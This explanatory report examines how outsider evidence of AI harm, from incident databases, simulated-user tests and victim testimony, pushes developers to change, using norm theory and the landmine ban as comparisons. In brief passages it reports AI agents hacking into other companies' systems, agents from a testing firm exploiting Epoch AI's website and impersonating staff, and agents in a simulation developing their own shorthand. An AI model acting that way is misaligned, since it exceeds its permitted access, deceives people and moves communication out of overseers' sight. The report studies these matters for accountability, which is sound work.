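# How Evidence of AI Harm Gathered by Outsiders Changes What Developers Do

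## Outsider evidence, norms and companies that have not signed

Campaign groups, scientists and governments have long collected evidence of the harm that certain weapons and products do, and used it to press the makers to change. The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines is among the best-known results. *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society* (Florini, 1998) describes how 122 governments met in Ottawa to sign a ban on producing, using, stockpiling and transferring the mines. Several major military powers objected, and China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Yet some of the states that never joined stopped making or exporting mines, even though they had made no promise to do so.

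It is similarly unclear whether outside evidence can move an AI company towards a rule it has not accepted. People outside the leading AI companies document injuries to users, test products for dangerous behaviour and publish what they find. Some of these companies have signed voluntary safety pledges, some have signed one and refused another, and some have signed none.

An *outsider evidence base* is a body of documented harm or test results compiled by people who neither work for nor answer to the companies concerned. A *norm* is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct that actors follow, or feel they must justify breaking, whether or not a law requires it. A *non-signatory* is a state or company that has not joined the treaty, code or pledge that puts the norm in writing. *Frontier developers* are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

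In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out that the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do without a norm against them. Such a justification is therefore evidence that a norm exists, but not that anyone's conduct has changed, and Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately treat those as separate questions.

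Outsiders come in three kinds. *Civil society* covers campaign groups, charities and the networks between them. By Florini's count, the landmine campaign grew from a handful of organisations to more than 1,000 in over sixty countries. *Scientists* bring measurement and professional standing. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists. *States* can also investigate and test, and they have powers that charities lack. When landmine talks stalled under a rule of unanimous consent, Canada opened a separate negotiation. A government may thus gather evidence against a company and later fine it, but these are separate roles even when the same ministry does both.

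It is not always clear who counts as an outsider. An auditor whom a company hires and pays is not on its staff, but may still answer to it.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, *emergence*, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker moved by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross, and he and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough states accept the norm, it passes a *tipping point* and enters the second stage, a *cascade*, in which governments adopt it largely because others have. In the last stage, *internalisation*, hardly anyone still debates the norm, as is now the case with women's right to vote.

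Women's suffrage gives the model its clearest numbers. From the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and before 1930 none did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In the next twenty years some forty-eight countries followed, including countries that faced no such pressure. Twenty states were about a third of those then existing, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. They find the same fraction in the landmine case, where 60 states supported a ban by May 1997 and the rush came afterwards. (They write that 124 states then ratified the treaty in December 1997. Florini's 122 signatures is the safer figure, since the treaty was still waiting for its fortieth ratification when she wrote.)

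Finnemore and Sikkink name three motives that lead a reluctant government to join the rush: legitimacy in the eyes of other states and its own citizens, the wish to belong, and its leaders' wish to think well of themselves. Much of this depends on identity. Once enough states of a certain kind behave in a certain way, a state that does otherwise weakens its claim to be of that kind.

The model was built for states and needs care when applied to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip where they do, and most of their examples are norms that succeeded (temperance is the main exception). There are also very few frontier developers. A third of ten companies is three or four, and a single holdout with a popular product can still do most of the harm. Their idea of a *critical* state, one whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose, is more useful. France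 and Britain were critical to a mine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Every large developer is critical in this sense.

Finnemore and Sikkink also assume that campaigners usually need a government's backing, but they allow for exceptions in a footnote. There they credit the political scientist Paul Wapner for the example of activists who go straight to a polluting company, as they did with McDonald's over its sandwich containers.

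Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that norms spread most easily when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when the chain from cause to effect is short. On that view, a chatbot that coaches a child in self-harm should provoke a public reaction far more readily than a model that might one day help someone build a weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink note that Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, disagreed. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that have no comparable taboo, so the nature of the harm cannot be the whole explanation. Campaigners have to connect a new complaint to an old prohibition, and sometimes they fail.

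### Going round an unresponsive target

Keck and Sikkink's best-known contribution, the *boomerang*, deals with cases where persuasion cannot work because nobody is listening. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* sets out its steps. Local activists try to change a policy, and their own government blocks them. They ask international organisations for help, and those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to press whoever is causing the blockage. The name describes how the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force.

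A complaint against a company need not cross a border. A parent or security researcher who writes to the developer and gets a form letter can take the same evidence to a regulator, a court, an advertiser or a bank. This is the main reason that not signing a code of conduct need not protect a company. A court's power over the company comes from law and a bank's from its loan, so neither depends on a signature.

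Campaigners have more leverage over a company that has signed up to a standard. Florini observed in 1998 that companies were increasingly agreeing to standards that no government had set, and that often the only way to enforce them was the threat of bad publicity when an outside group caught a company breaking its word. If a company has not signed, campaigners can still say that it did harm but not that it broke a promise, so they depend more on third parties with power of their own.

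*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that reverse the boomerang pattern. International organisations start them after being blocked at the international level, and bring in local groups later. These campaigns have a legitimacy problem because they cannot simply claim to speak for people who asked for help. Florini raised a related worry about the landmine network, that the Westerners who supplied most of its money, organisation and intellectual leadership might end up choosing which of the world's problems get solved. The same question of legitimacy arises with outside evidence about AI whenever a well-funded research group, rather than the people who were harmed, decides what to measure.

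### From a documented harm to a changed product

Together, these accounts describe a process with six steps: someone documents a harm, someone attributes it to a named actor, people believe the finding, an audience with leverage takes it up, the actor changes, and others copy the change.

Suppose a research group opens test accounts as thirteen-year-olds and finds that a popular chatbot gives them starvation diets. If the report refers only to "AI chatbots", no company has to answer for it. If it names the product but doesn't include the conversations, the company can call the results unrepresentative, and many readers will dismiss them. If everyone believes the report but nobody with power over the company cares, it gets a day of headlines. The company is forced to choose how to respond only when someone with that power acts, such as an attorney general opening an inquiry. If it then adds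 a safeguard, rivals may add the same one before anyone tests them. Each of these steps depends on the ones before it.

The choice itself comes down to a simple rule: a company changes when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the cost of changing. Write $p_i$ for the chance that audience $i$ acts against the company, $L_i$ for what the company loses if it does, and $C$ for the cost of changing, which includes engineering, delay and lost sales. The company changes when

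$$\sum_i p_i L_i > C.$$

Different audiences work on different terms.

| Audience | Term it mainly alters | How |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | $p$ and $L$ | A ruling makes the next claim likelier to succeed, and damages set its price |
| Regulators | $p$ | An open investigation makes a penalty likelier |
| Lawmakers | $L$ and $C$ | They set penalties, and by binding rivals too they reduce the ground a company loses by changing |
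| Customers and advertisers | $L$ | They take their money elsewhere |
| Banks and investors | $L$ | They make capital dearer or withdraw it |
| Scientists and rival developers | $C$ | They show that a cheaper fix works |

Suppose a fix would cost a company $20 million. Without it, the company sees a 5% chance of losing $200 million in court, a 10% chance of a $50 million fine and a 50% chance of losing $6 million in sales. The expected cost of continuing is $10 million plus $5 million plus $3 million, or $18 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the company doesn't change. Then an outside study gives plaintiffs the proof they lacked, and the chance of losing in court rises to 10%. The expected cost rises to $28 million, and the company makes the fix. It would also have done so without the study if a rival had published a method that cut the cost of the fix to $12 million.

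Two features of the rule explain much of the disappointment with outsider evidence. Executives estimate the probabilities themselves, so sound evidence may have no effect until a first lawsuit shows them that someone will use it. Companies also usually bear the cost of changing now, while the penalties are years away, which favours carrying on as before.

This rule may be too crude. Finnemore and Sikkink would accept part of it, since they reject the opposition between norms and rational calculation and describe campaigners who calculate how to change what other people want. But they also think that leaders follow norms to protect their self-respect, and that people follow an internalised norm without calculating at all. The rule can include shame as one more disadvantage, but if every motive counts as a disadvantage, any change will fit the rule and it predicts nothing. It is best used to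 describe which of its terms a piece of evidence changed, and by how much.

### What the frontier developers have signed

Three voluntary documents matter most as of December 2026. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

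The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), thirteen independent experts drew it up in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to join. In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, with xAI listed separately because it had accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had said it would not sign, was not on the list.

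A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is one way to show compliance, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers that don't sign must show it by other means. Meta's position in Europe therefore differs from that of the United States, which has no obligations under the landmine treaty. By not signing, Meta gave up the legal certainty that signatories have, according to Reuters.

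The newest document is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. No court can enforce the accord, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump described the approach as self-policing. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. It also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the accord to Trump and then drafted it.

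| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
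| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

A company is a "non-signatory" only in relation to a particular document, so the label is weak evidence of its character. Meta refused a code that outside experts wrote and signed an accord that its chief executive reportedly drafted, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. A signature is also poor evidence that outsiders changed a company's behavior, since a company may commit to what it already does, and several developers have weakened pledges that they wrote themselves.

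### Four tests of influence

A company that changes after a damning report may have changed because of the report, or may have planned to anyway. Four questions help tell these two cases apart.

One test of whether evidence changed a company's behavior is whether the change came after the evidence. This is the easiest test to pass and proves the least. The relevant date is the day the company learned of the finding, which may be well before publication if the researchers warned it privately.

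One test of a report's effect is whether the companies it named changed more than similar companies it didn't name. If failures fell by 30 percentage points at the named company and by 25 at the others, something common to the whole industry probably explains most of the drop. But rivals who copy the fix for fear of being named next also shrink the gap, so the most influential evidence can look the least influential. The order of events helps separate the two explanations, because rivals who copy a fix make the change after the named company does.

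If a company changes the exact behaviour described in a report but leaves similar behaviours alone, it was probably responding to the report. Too close a match is also a bad sign, because the company may be *fixing to the test*, which means improving only what the outside test measures.

If a safeguard disappears after press coverage ends, the developer was responding to the attention, and the harm may return unnoticed.

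None of the four relies on a falling count of reported harms, which could be a misleading measure. Sikkink (2018) argues in *The Information Paradox* that campaigners who are good at raising issues and gathering information can make their own work look ineffective, because better recording turns up more cases even where conduct is improving.

The tests give mixed results for the recent White House accord. It came after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, so the timing is consistent with the incidents having prompted it. The content is at least partly consistent too, because the internal controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to systems unintentionally. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, but so did four others, and Microsoft and Amazon did not, so the comparison between named and unnamed companies is less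 clear. Even if the incidents prompted the accord, it is a weak example of outsider influence, because much of the evidence came from the companies' own disclosures.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the first dates anyone can use to check whether the accord lasts. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

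## How outsiders collect evidence of AI harm and what it can prove

Before outside evidence can change a product, someone has to record a harm and identify whose system was involved. Outsiders mostly do this by collecting news reports in public databases, testing products while posing as ordinary users, and gathering testimony from people who say they suffered harm. These methods can show that something happened, but they are much worse at showing how often, because usually only the company knows how many people use its product and for what.

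### Incident databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published documents, mainly news articles, which anyone can submit through a web form. Editors decide which of them describe an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes both as voluntary databases that filter submissions from the public. It adds that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and that neither industry nor government has given these databases much support.

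The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses software to collect news articles, group those about the same event and write summaries. The published summaries carry a notice that they are not the OECD's official views. The monitor also counts *hazards*, events that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026, for example, it listed a company's study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets rules for AIID editors under which such a study would normally be an *issue*, a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than an incident.

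### One event, from report to numbered incident

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, and opposing lawyers found mistakes in it. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge on 18 April. He admitted that some of the errors were AI "hallucinations", or material made up by a language model.

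The case is now *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database, and Atherton and McGregor use it as an example in their guide. Editors created the entry before the guide's current version, dated 1 October 2026, so what follows describes how they would handle the case today.

Someone first submits an article, such as the Reuters story of 21 April, with its web address, title, author, date and full text. This becomes a *report*, which is a piece of evidence about an incident. An *incident* is the editors' short account of an event, and it can have many reports. If a court later fines the firm, that news becomes another report on the same incident, so that a long-running scandal isn't counted as several incidents.

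An editor then searches for an existing entry and, if there is none, asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was there harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essentials? To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Under their rule for legal errors, a false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally not an incident, but it becomes one when it reaches a court.

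The editor dates an incident to the event itself where possible, and uses the date of a lawsuit or news story only if nothing better exists. Incident 1558 is therefore dated 9 April, the day of the court filing. The monitor's entry for the same event, OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), is dated 21 April, when the press began covering it. Anyone who merges the two databases by date would miss the match.

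Next the editor records who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The entry names the firm and Dietderich as users, and includes the court and the parties to the case among those harmed. It lists the developer only as "Generative AI developers", because the public record does not identify the tool and Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess. The title is also cautious, describing the firm as "reportedly" filing the errors, although the firm admitted them and the current guide would let an editor state an admitted event as fact. The finished entry has three news reports, a named editor and a link to a court document.

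This is good evidence that AI-invented material reached a federal court, since the firm said so. But it puts no pressure on any AI company, because it doesn't name one. The editors check that a record matches its sources but not whether the sources are right, so most entries are only as reliable as the journalism or court papers behind them.

### Rising counts

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 869 incidents in January 2025. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828. The database has roughly doubled in under two years, although the two figures are not quite comparable because editors sometimes retire a number when they merge duplicates.

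The AI Incident Database is also growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists incidents 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 more for the following three months. The figures for February to April 2026 and for the period since August can be worked out from the incident numbers at which the neighbouring batches begin and end.

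| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | up to 210 | about 60 |

The OECD's total is about ten times as large. It rose from about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 19,011 in mid-November, when the OECD noted that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news.

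None of this establishes that AI is becoming more harmful, or less. Let $N$ be the number of recorded incidents, $U$ the number of users, $r$ the number of harms per user and $c$ the share of harms that reach the database. Then

$$N = U \times r \times c.$$

A hypothetical chatbot has 50 million users in its first year, and the database records 100 incidents, or 2 per million users. In the second year it has 200 million users and 180 recorded incidents, or 0.9 per million. The company can say its product is getting safer because the recorded rate has fallen by more than half, while its critics can say incidents are soaring because the count has risen by 80%.

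Both would be claiming too much, because neither knows $c$. If the database caught 2% of harms in the first year and 1% in the second, the true rate fell only from 100 to 90 per million. If it caught 0.5% in the second year, the true rate rose to 180 per million. A company that published its user numbers would reveal $U$ but not $c$. The OECD's falling share doesn't help much either, because its denominator is news about AI, so a burst of product launches would lower the share without preventing any harm.

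The value of $c$ changes in practice. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led him to work backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents in that batch concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search was worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had barely noticed, but it also made the count depend partly on what one editor found interesting.

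### What happens after an incident is on record

The most useful study of the AIID for this report is *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examines who responded to incidents rather than what went wrong technically. The researchers downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted every incident by who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They then read the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

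Editors had tagged 163 reports in this way. At the time, the database defined a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for building or using the system. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not fit that definition. Many recorded the reactions of other people, such as parents, police or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame someone else. For instance, when *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles by invented authors, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

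Only 5 were official and proactive responses from a developer or deployer. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place and 163 in another. Five is 3% of 163, which fits the 97% figure, but 8% of 64.) They included Microsoft's blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, a security company's report on a robot that ran into a toddler, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini. In each case the company promised to improve but did not say what it had learned or would do differently. None of the 163 appeared to come directly from a company, although the database had invited companies to contribute.

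Richards and colleagues found no more accountability where everyone knew who was responsible. One organisation both built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents where nobody knew the developer or the operator made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with responses.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than they first suggest. With only 48 incidents, 33% is 16, compared with about 22 at the overall share, and chance could produce that gap. The other gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but those cases had no known culprit who could respond. Most involved deepfakes, and the editors were recording public anger at having nobody to hold to account. The study therefore shows that known companies often say little, but not that companies would say more if they were anonymous.

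Among incidents where a company harmed users of its own system, seven had responses, and in three of them the authorities used existing trade or data law. The other four mostly led to a statement or the temporary loss of a feature. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot harmed users, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this pattern tentative, and two Microsoft cases are weak evidence, but it fits the idea that evidence changes a company's behaviour by reaching audiences with power over it. They also found no responses from large technology companies in incidents where another business had deployed their language models, which is worrying because companies now often sell AI that way.

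The database's definition of a response has since changed. Atherton and McGregor define it as a concrete action that anyone, including a regulator, court or legislature, takes because of an incident. This is closer to what editors were already recording, but future counts of responses cannot be compared with the 5 out of 163.

Richards and colleagues report that the press prefers surprising and controversial events, that only a small fraction of press reports reach the database, and that nearly all of those are in English. The number of reports on an incident also does not measure public interest. One prolific submitter told them that he or she stopped adding articles when they contained nothing new, or when time ran out. Collecting more of the same kind of report cannot fix this *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the record.

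### What the recorded harms look like

Selection effects matter less to someone who wants to know what kinds of harm exist. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They coded each incident once for the harm to the individual child and once for the most immediate thing that had gone wrong.

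Harm to dignity and identity was the largest category, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualised depiction. Psychological harm came next with 409. Of the causes, 779 incidents were attributed to how people or organisations had deployed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failure of the model and 59 to the handling of private data. In one case, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, and the harm came from sending armed police before anyone had checked.

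Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate the harms to children that appear most often in the public record. That is plausible, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. The study assigns each incident only its most immediate cause, which tends to favour deployment over earlier flaws. When two coders classified causes in a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want 0.8 for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings on causes provisional. (Classification by machine needs similar checks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparing eight language models with expert reviewers.) Jiao and colleagues also warn that sexualised images may dominate the record because they make news, while a child's gradually growing dependence on a chatbot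 produces no event to report.

Rao and colleagues compared the AIID's 869 incidents with the risks that developers mention themselves. They took those risks from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, each of which can have a *model card* describing its uses and limits. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content.

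| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' stated risks | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap is large for malicious use, and much of it is fraud. But most of these cards don't come from frontier developers, and in many scam cases nobody knows which model the scammer used, so the comparison sets cards for one group of systems against harms done by another. It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI or Google overlooks fraud, and a smaller mistake to conclude that press coverage reflects how common each harm is. The database can still show developers a type of harm they left off their lists, and a few well-documented cases are enough for that.

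### Tests with simulated users

Testers can collect evidence without waiting for a news story by opening an account with a chosen age, following a script and saving the results. Jiao and colleagues cite a test in which My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. An investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that TikTok's recommendations led new users to false or misleading material about the war in Ukraine within an hour of signing up (AIID Incident 185).

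Testers decide which checks to include in such a test. Good testers publish the prompts and full conversations, record the date and product version, repeat each conversation several times, and have a second person judge the answers without seeing the first person's verdict. A comparison account that differs only in its stated age can show whether the product treats children differently. The test produces transcripts that anyone can read and a failure rate for that set of prompts.

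A single transcript can prove that a failure is possible, but finding no failures proves much less. If a chatbot passes 60 independent test conversations, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, because a chatbot that fails 5% of the time would pass all 60 in about one of every twenty such tests ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). In a product with millions of users, that rate would mean a lot of failures.

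The failure rate from a test is also easy to misread. Imagine that testers write 200 prompts designed to extract instructions for self-harm and the chatbot complies with 80, a failure rate of 40%. The company replies that only 0.002% of conversations contain such instructions. On the following invented figures, both are telling the truth:

- The chatbot has 1 billion conversations a month.
- One in 2,000 concerns self-harm, which makes 500,000.
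- Real users are less devious than testers, and the chatbot fails in 4% of these conversations, which makes 20,000.
- Twenty thousand out of a billion is 0.002%.

The *denominator*, the total that the count of harms is divided by, is 200 hard prompts in the first case and all conversations in the second. The 40% is useless as an estimate of how often the product does harm. The 0.002%, though small, amounts to 20,000 dangerous answers a month, probably to the people least able to cope with them. The 4% matters most, but outsiders can't calculate it because they have no sample of real conversations. A company could give them one, or at least publish the number of conversations on the subject.

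A test also doesn't show that anyone came to harm, since the thirteen-year-old doesn't exist. For this reason, Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude a failure that occurs only in testing from the incident count.

### Testimony from those harmed

Unlike a test, testimony can describe harm to a real person. It starts with someone's account of what happened, ideally supported by chat logs, bank records or medical notes. Outsiders check the account by looking for other witnesses and records made at the time, and by asking the company for its side. The result is a single case, but a reader can follow the events from the AI's output to the injury.

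Witness accounts can have an effect even when the physical evidence is missing. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly used AI to make nude images of more than 30 female classmates. The police recovered no images, and the case rested on accounts from students and staff who had seen them in private chats. Richards and colleagues count 21 tagged responses to the incident in the AI Incident Database. One 14-year-old and her mother met lawmakers in Washington. The state of New Jersey promised new legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

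However, the new laws were aimed almost entirely at whoever makes or shares the images. Richards and colleagues note that the debate largely ignored the social media companies whose services help hide the culprits. The girls could testify to what had happened to them but not to how the app or the platform worked. Testimony therefore tends to be strong evidence of harm but weak evidence of which system caused it, unless the victim was talking to a named chatbot and kept the conversation.

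Even a complete chat log doesn't prove what caused an injury. If someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the log shows what the chatbot wrote but not whether the person would otherwise have lived. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep the word "alleged" even after a company settles a case, unless the company admits wrongdoing. Court is usually the best place to test claims about cause, because lawyers can obtain internal records that outsiders cannot.

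Victims with technical skills can collect better evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published its own account of three events in late October 2026, when AI agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit its website and impersonated its staff. Trajectory said that the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch declined to name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved. That restraint makes the rest of its account more believable, but it also means that, as in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, no developer has to account for what the agents did.

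### Why aviation learns more from its accidents

The founders of the AIID took aviation as their model. Flying has become much safer over several decades, and shared records of accidents get some of the credit. But these records depend on powers that no AI database has. AIID editors work from newspaper articles, while in the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and its investigators can take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders.

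The difference is in the investigation more than in the technology. Richards and colleagues point to the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash, which public bodies investigated as a transport accident. Carl Macrae, a researcher, was able to use the resulting documents to identify 24 separate sources of risk, including organisational ones. Most incidents in the AIID have no comparable documentation, so other developers learn that a system failed but not why it failed.

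People in aviation can also report mistakes before they become accidents. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration, for pilots, controllers, technicians and others. They cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the agency's records. In the terms used above, that is an estimate of $c$, which no one can give for chatbots.

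One objection to copying aviation is that people won't report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant both to teach and to punish, because the two aims require opposite designs. Aviation partly avoids this problem by separating them, and US law bars the Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. The AIID can do neither job fully because it has too little detail to teach engineers and no power to punish companies, though a regulator or plaintiff may use what it publishes.

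### What reporting duties add

Governments have started to require some of the information that outsiders cannot get. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting requirements for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since passed its own.

The EU's AI Act has two such reporting duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must tell a national authority about *serious incidents*, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died, and must then investigate. A law of July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty will have little effect before then. The other duty already applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They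 must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The threshold is high. Qualifying incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A false court citation would not qualify, and in most cases neither would a chatbot encouraging one teenager to harm himself.

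These duties bring in facts from inside companies, which the databases have never contained. But the company still investigates itself first, and the reports go to officials rather than the public. Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, so outsiders will learn roughly what kinds of incident occurred but not whose models were involved.

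## Landmines and cluster munitions: changes among states and manufacturers outside the treaties

Landmine campaigners began with better records than the AI databases have, because surgeons had treated many of the victims. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran hospitals for people wounded in war, and its staff recorded what had caused each wound. In *Injuries from Antipersonnel Mines* (1991), the surgeons Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver reviewed the files of 757 mine patients at two of these hospitals and found three patterns of injury. People who had stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg, and they needed the most blood and time in surgery. People near a mine when it went off had scattered fragment wounds. People who had picked up a mine had severe injuries to the hands, arms and face.

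Surgeons could usually tell from a wound that a mine had caused it, so it was fairly easy to attribute the harm to a type of weapon. The medical files couldn't show who had laid the mine or how many people had died before they reached a hospital.

Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, sent researchers to Cambodia and published *Landmines in Cambodia: The Coward's War* in 1991. The report estimated that about one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb to a mine. Nobody has a comparable national rate for harm from chatbots. The two groups also called for a complete ban on mines, while the existing law, a 1980 agreement, only regulated how armies used them. In 1992 both groups helped to found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

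Governments could still argue that mines saved their soldiers' lives, so the ICRC commissioned Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer, to examine what mines had achieved in 26 conflicts since 1940. In *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), he found no case in which they had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Minefields slowed an enemy only if troops watched them and covered them with fire, which was expensive and dangerous, and armies often killed their own men with mines they had laid. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, made a similar case to President Clinton in an open letter that April.

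The ICRC had called for a ban two years before Blagden's study appeared, so the study was not neutral. It also set a demanding standard, since few weapons decide a war on their own and a mine that delays an attack by an hour may still be worth having. The Pentagon continued to regard mines as essential to the defence of South Korea, but after 1996 a defence ministry that wanted to keep its mines had to explain their military purpose.

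Evidence about amputees gave governments stronger diplomatic and moral reasons to give up mines, while Blagden's study weakened their main reason for keeping them, which was the protection mines provide. A defence ministry might value that protection at 10 and put the diplomatic and moral drawbacks of keeping mines at 4. Evidence about amputees alone would raise the 4 to 7, and Blagden's study alone would lower the 10 to 6. In either case the ministry would keep its mines, because their value would still exceed the drawbacks. With both, the drawbacks are 7 and the value is 6, so the ministry gives them up.

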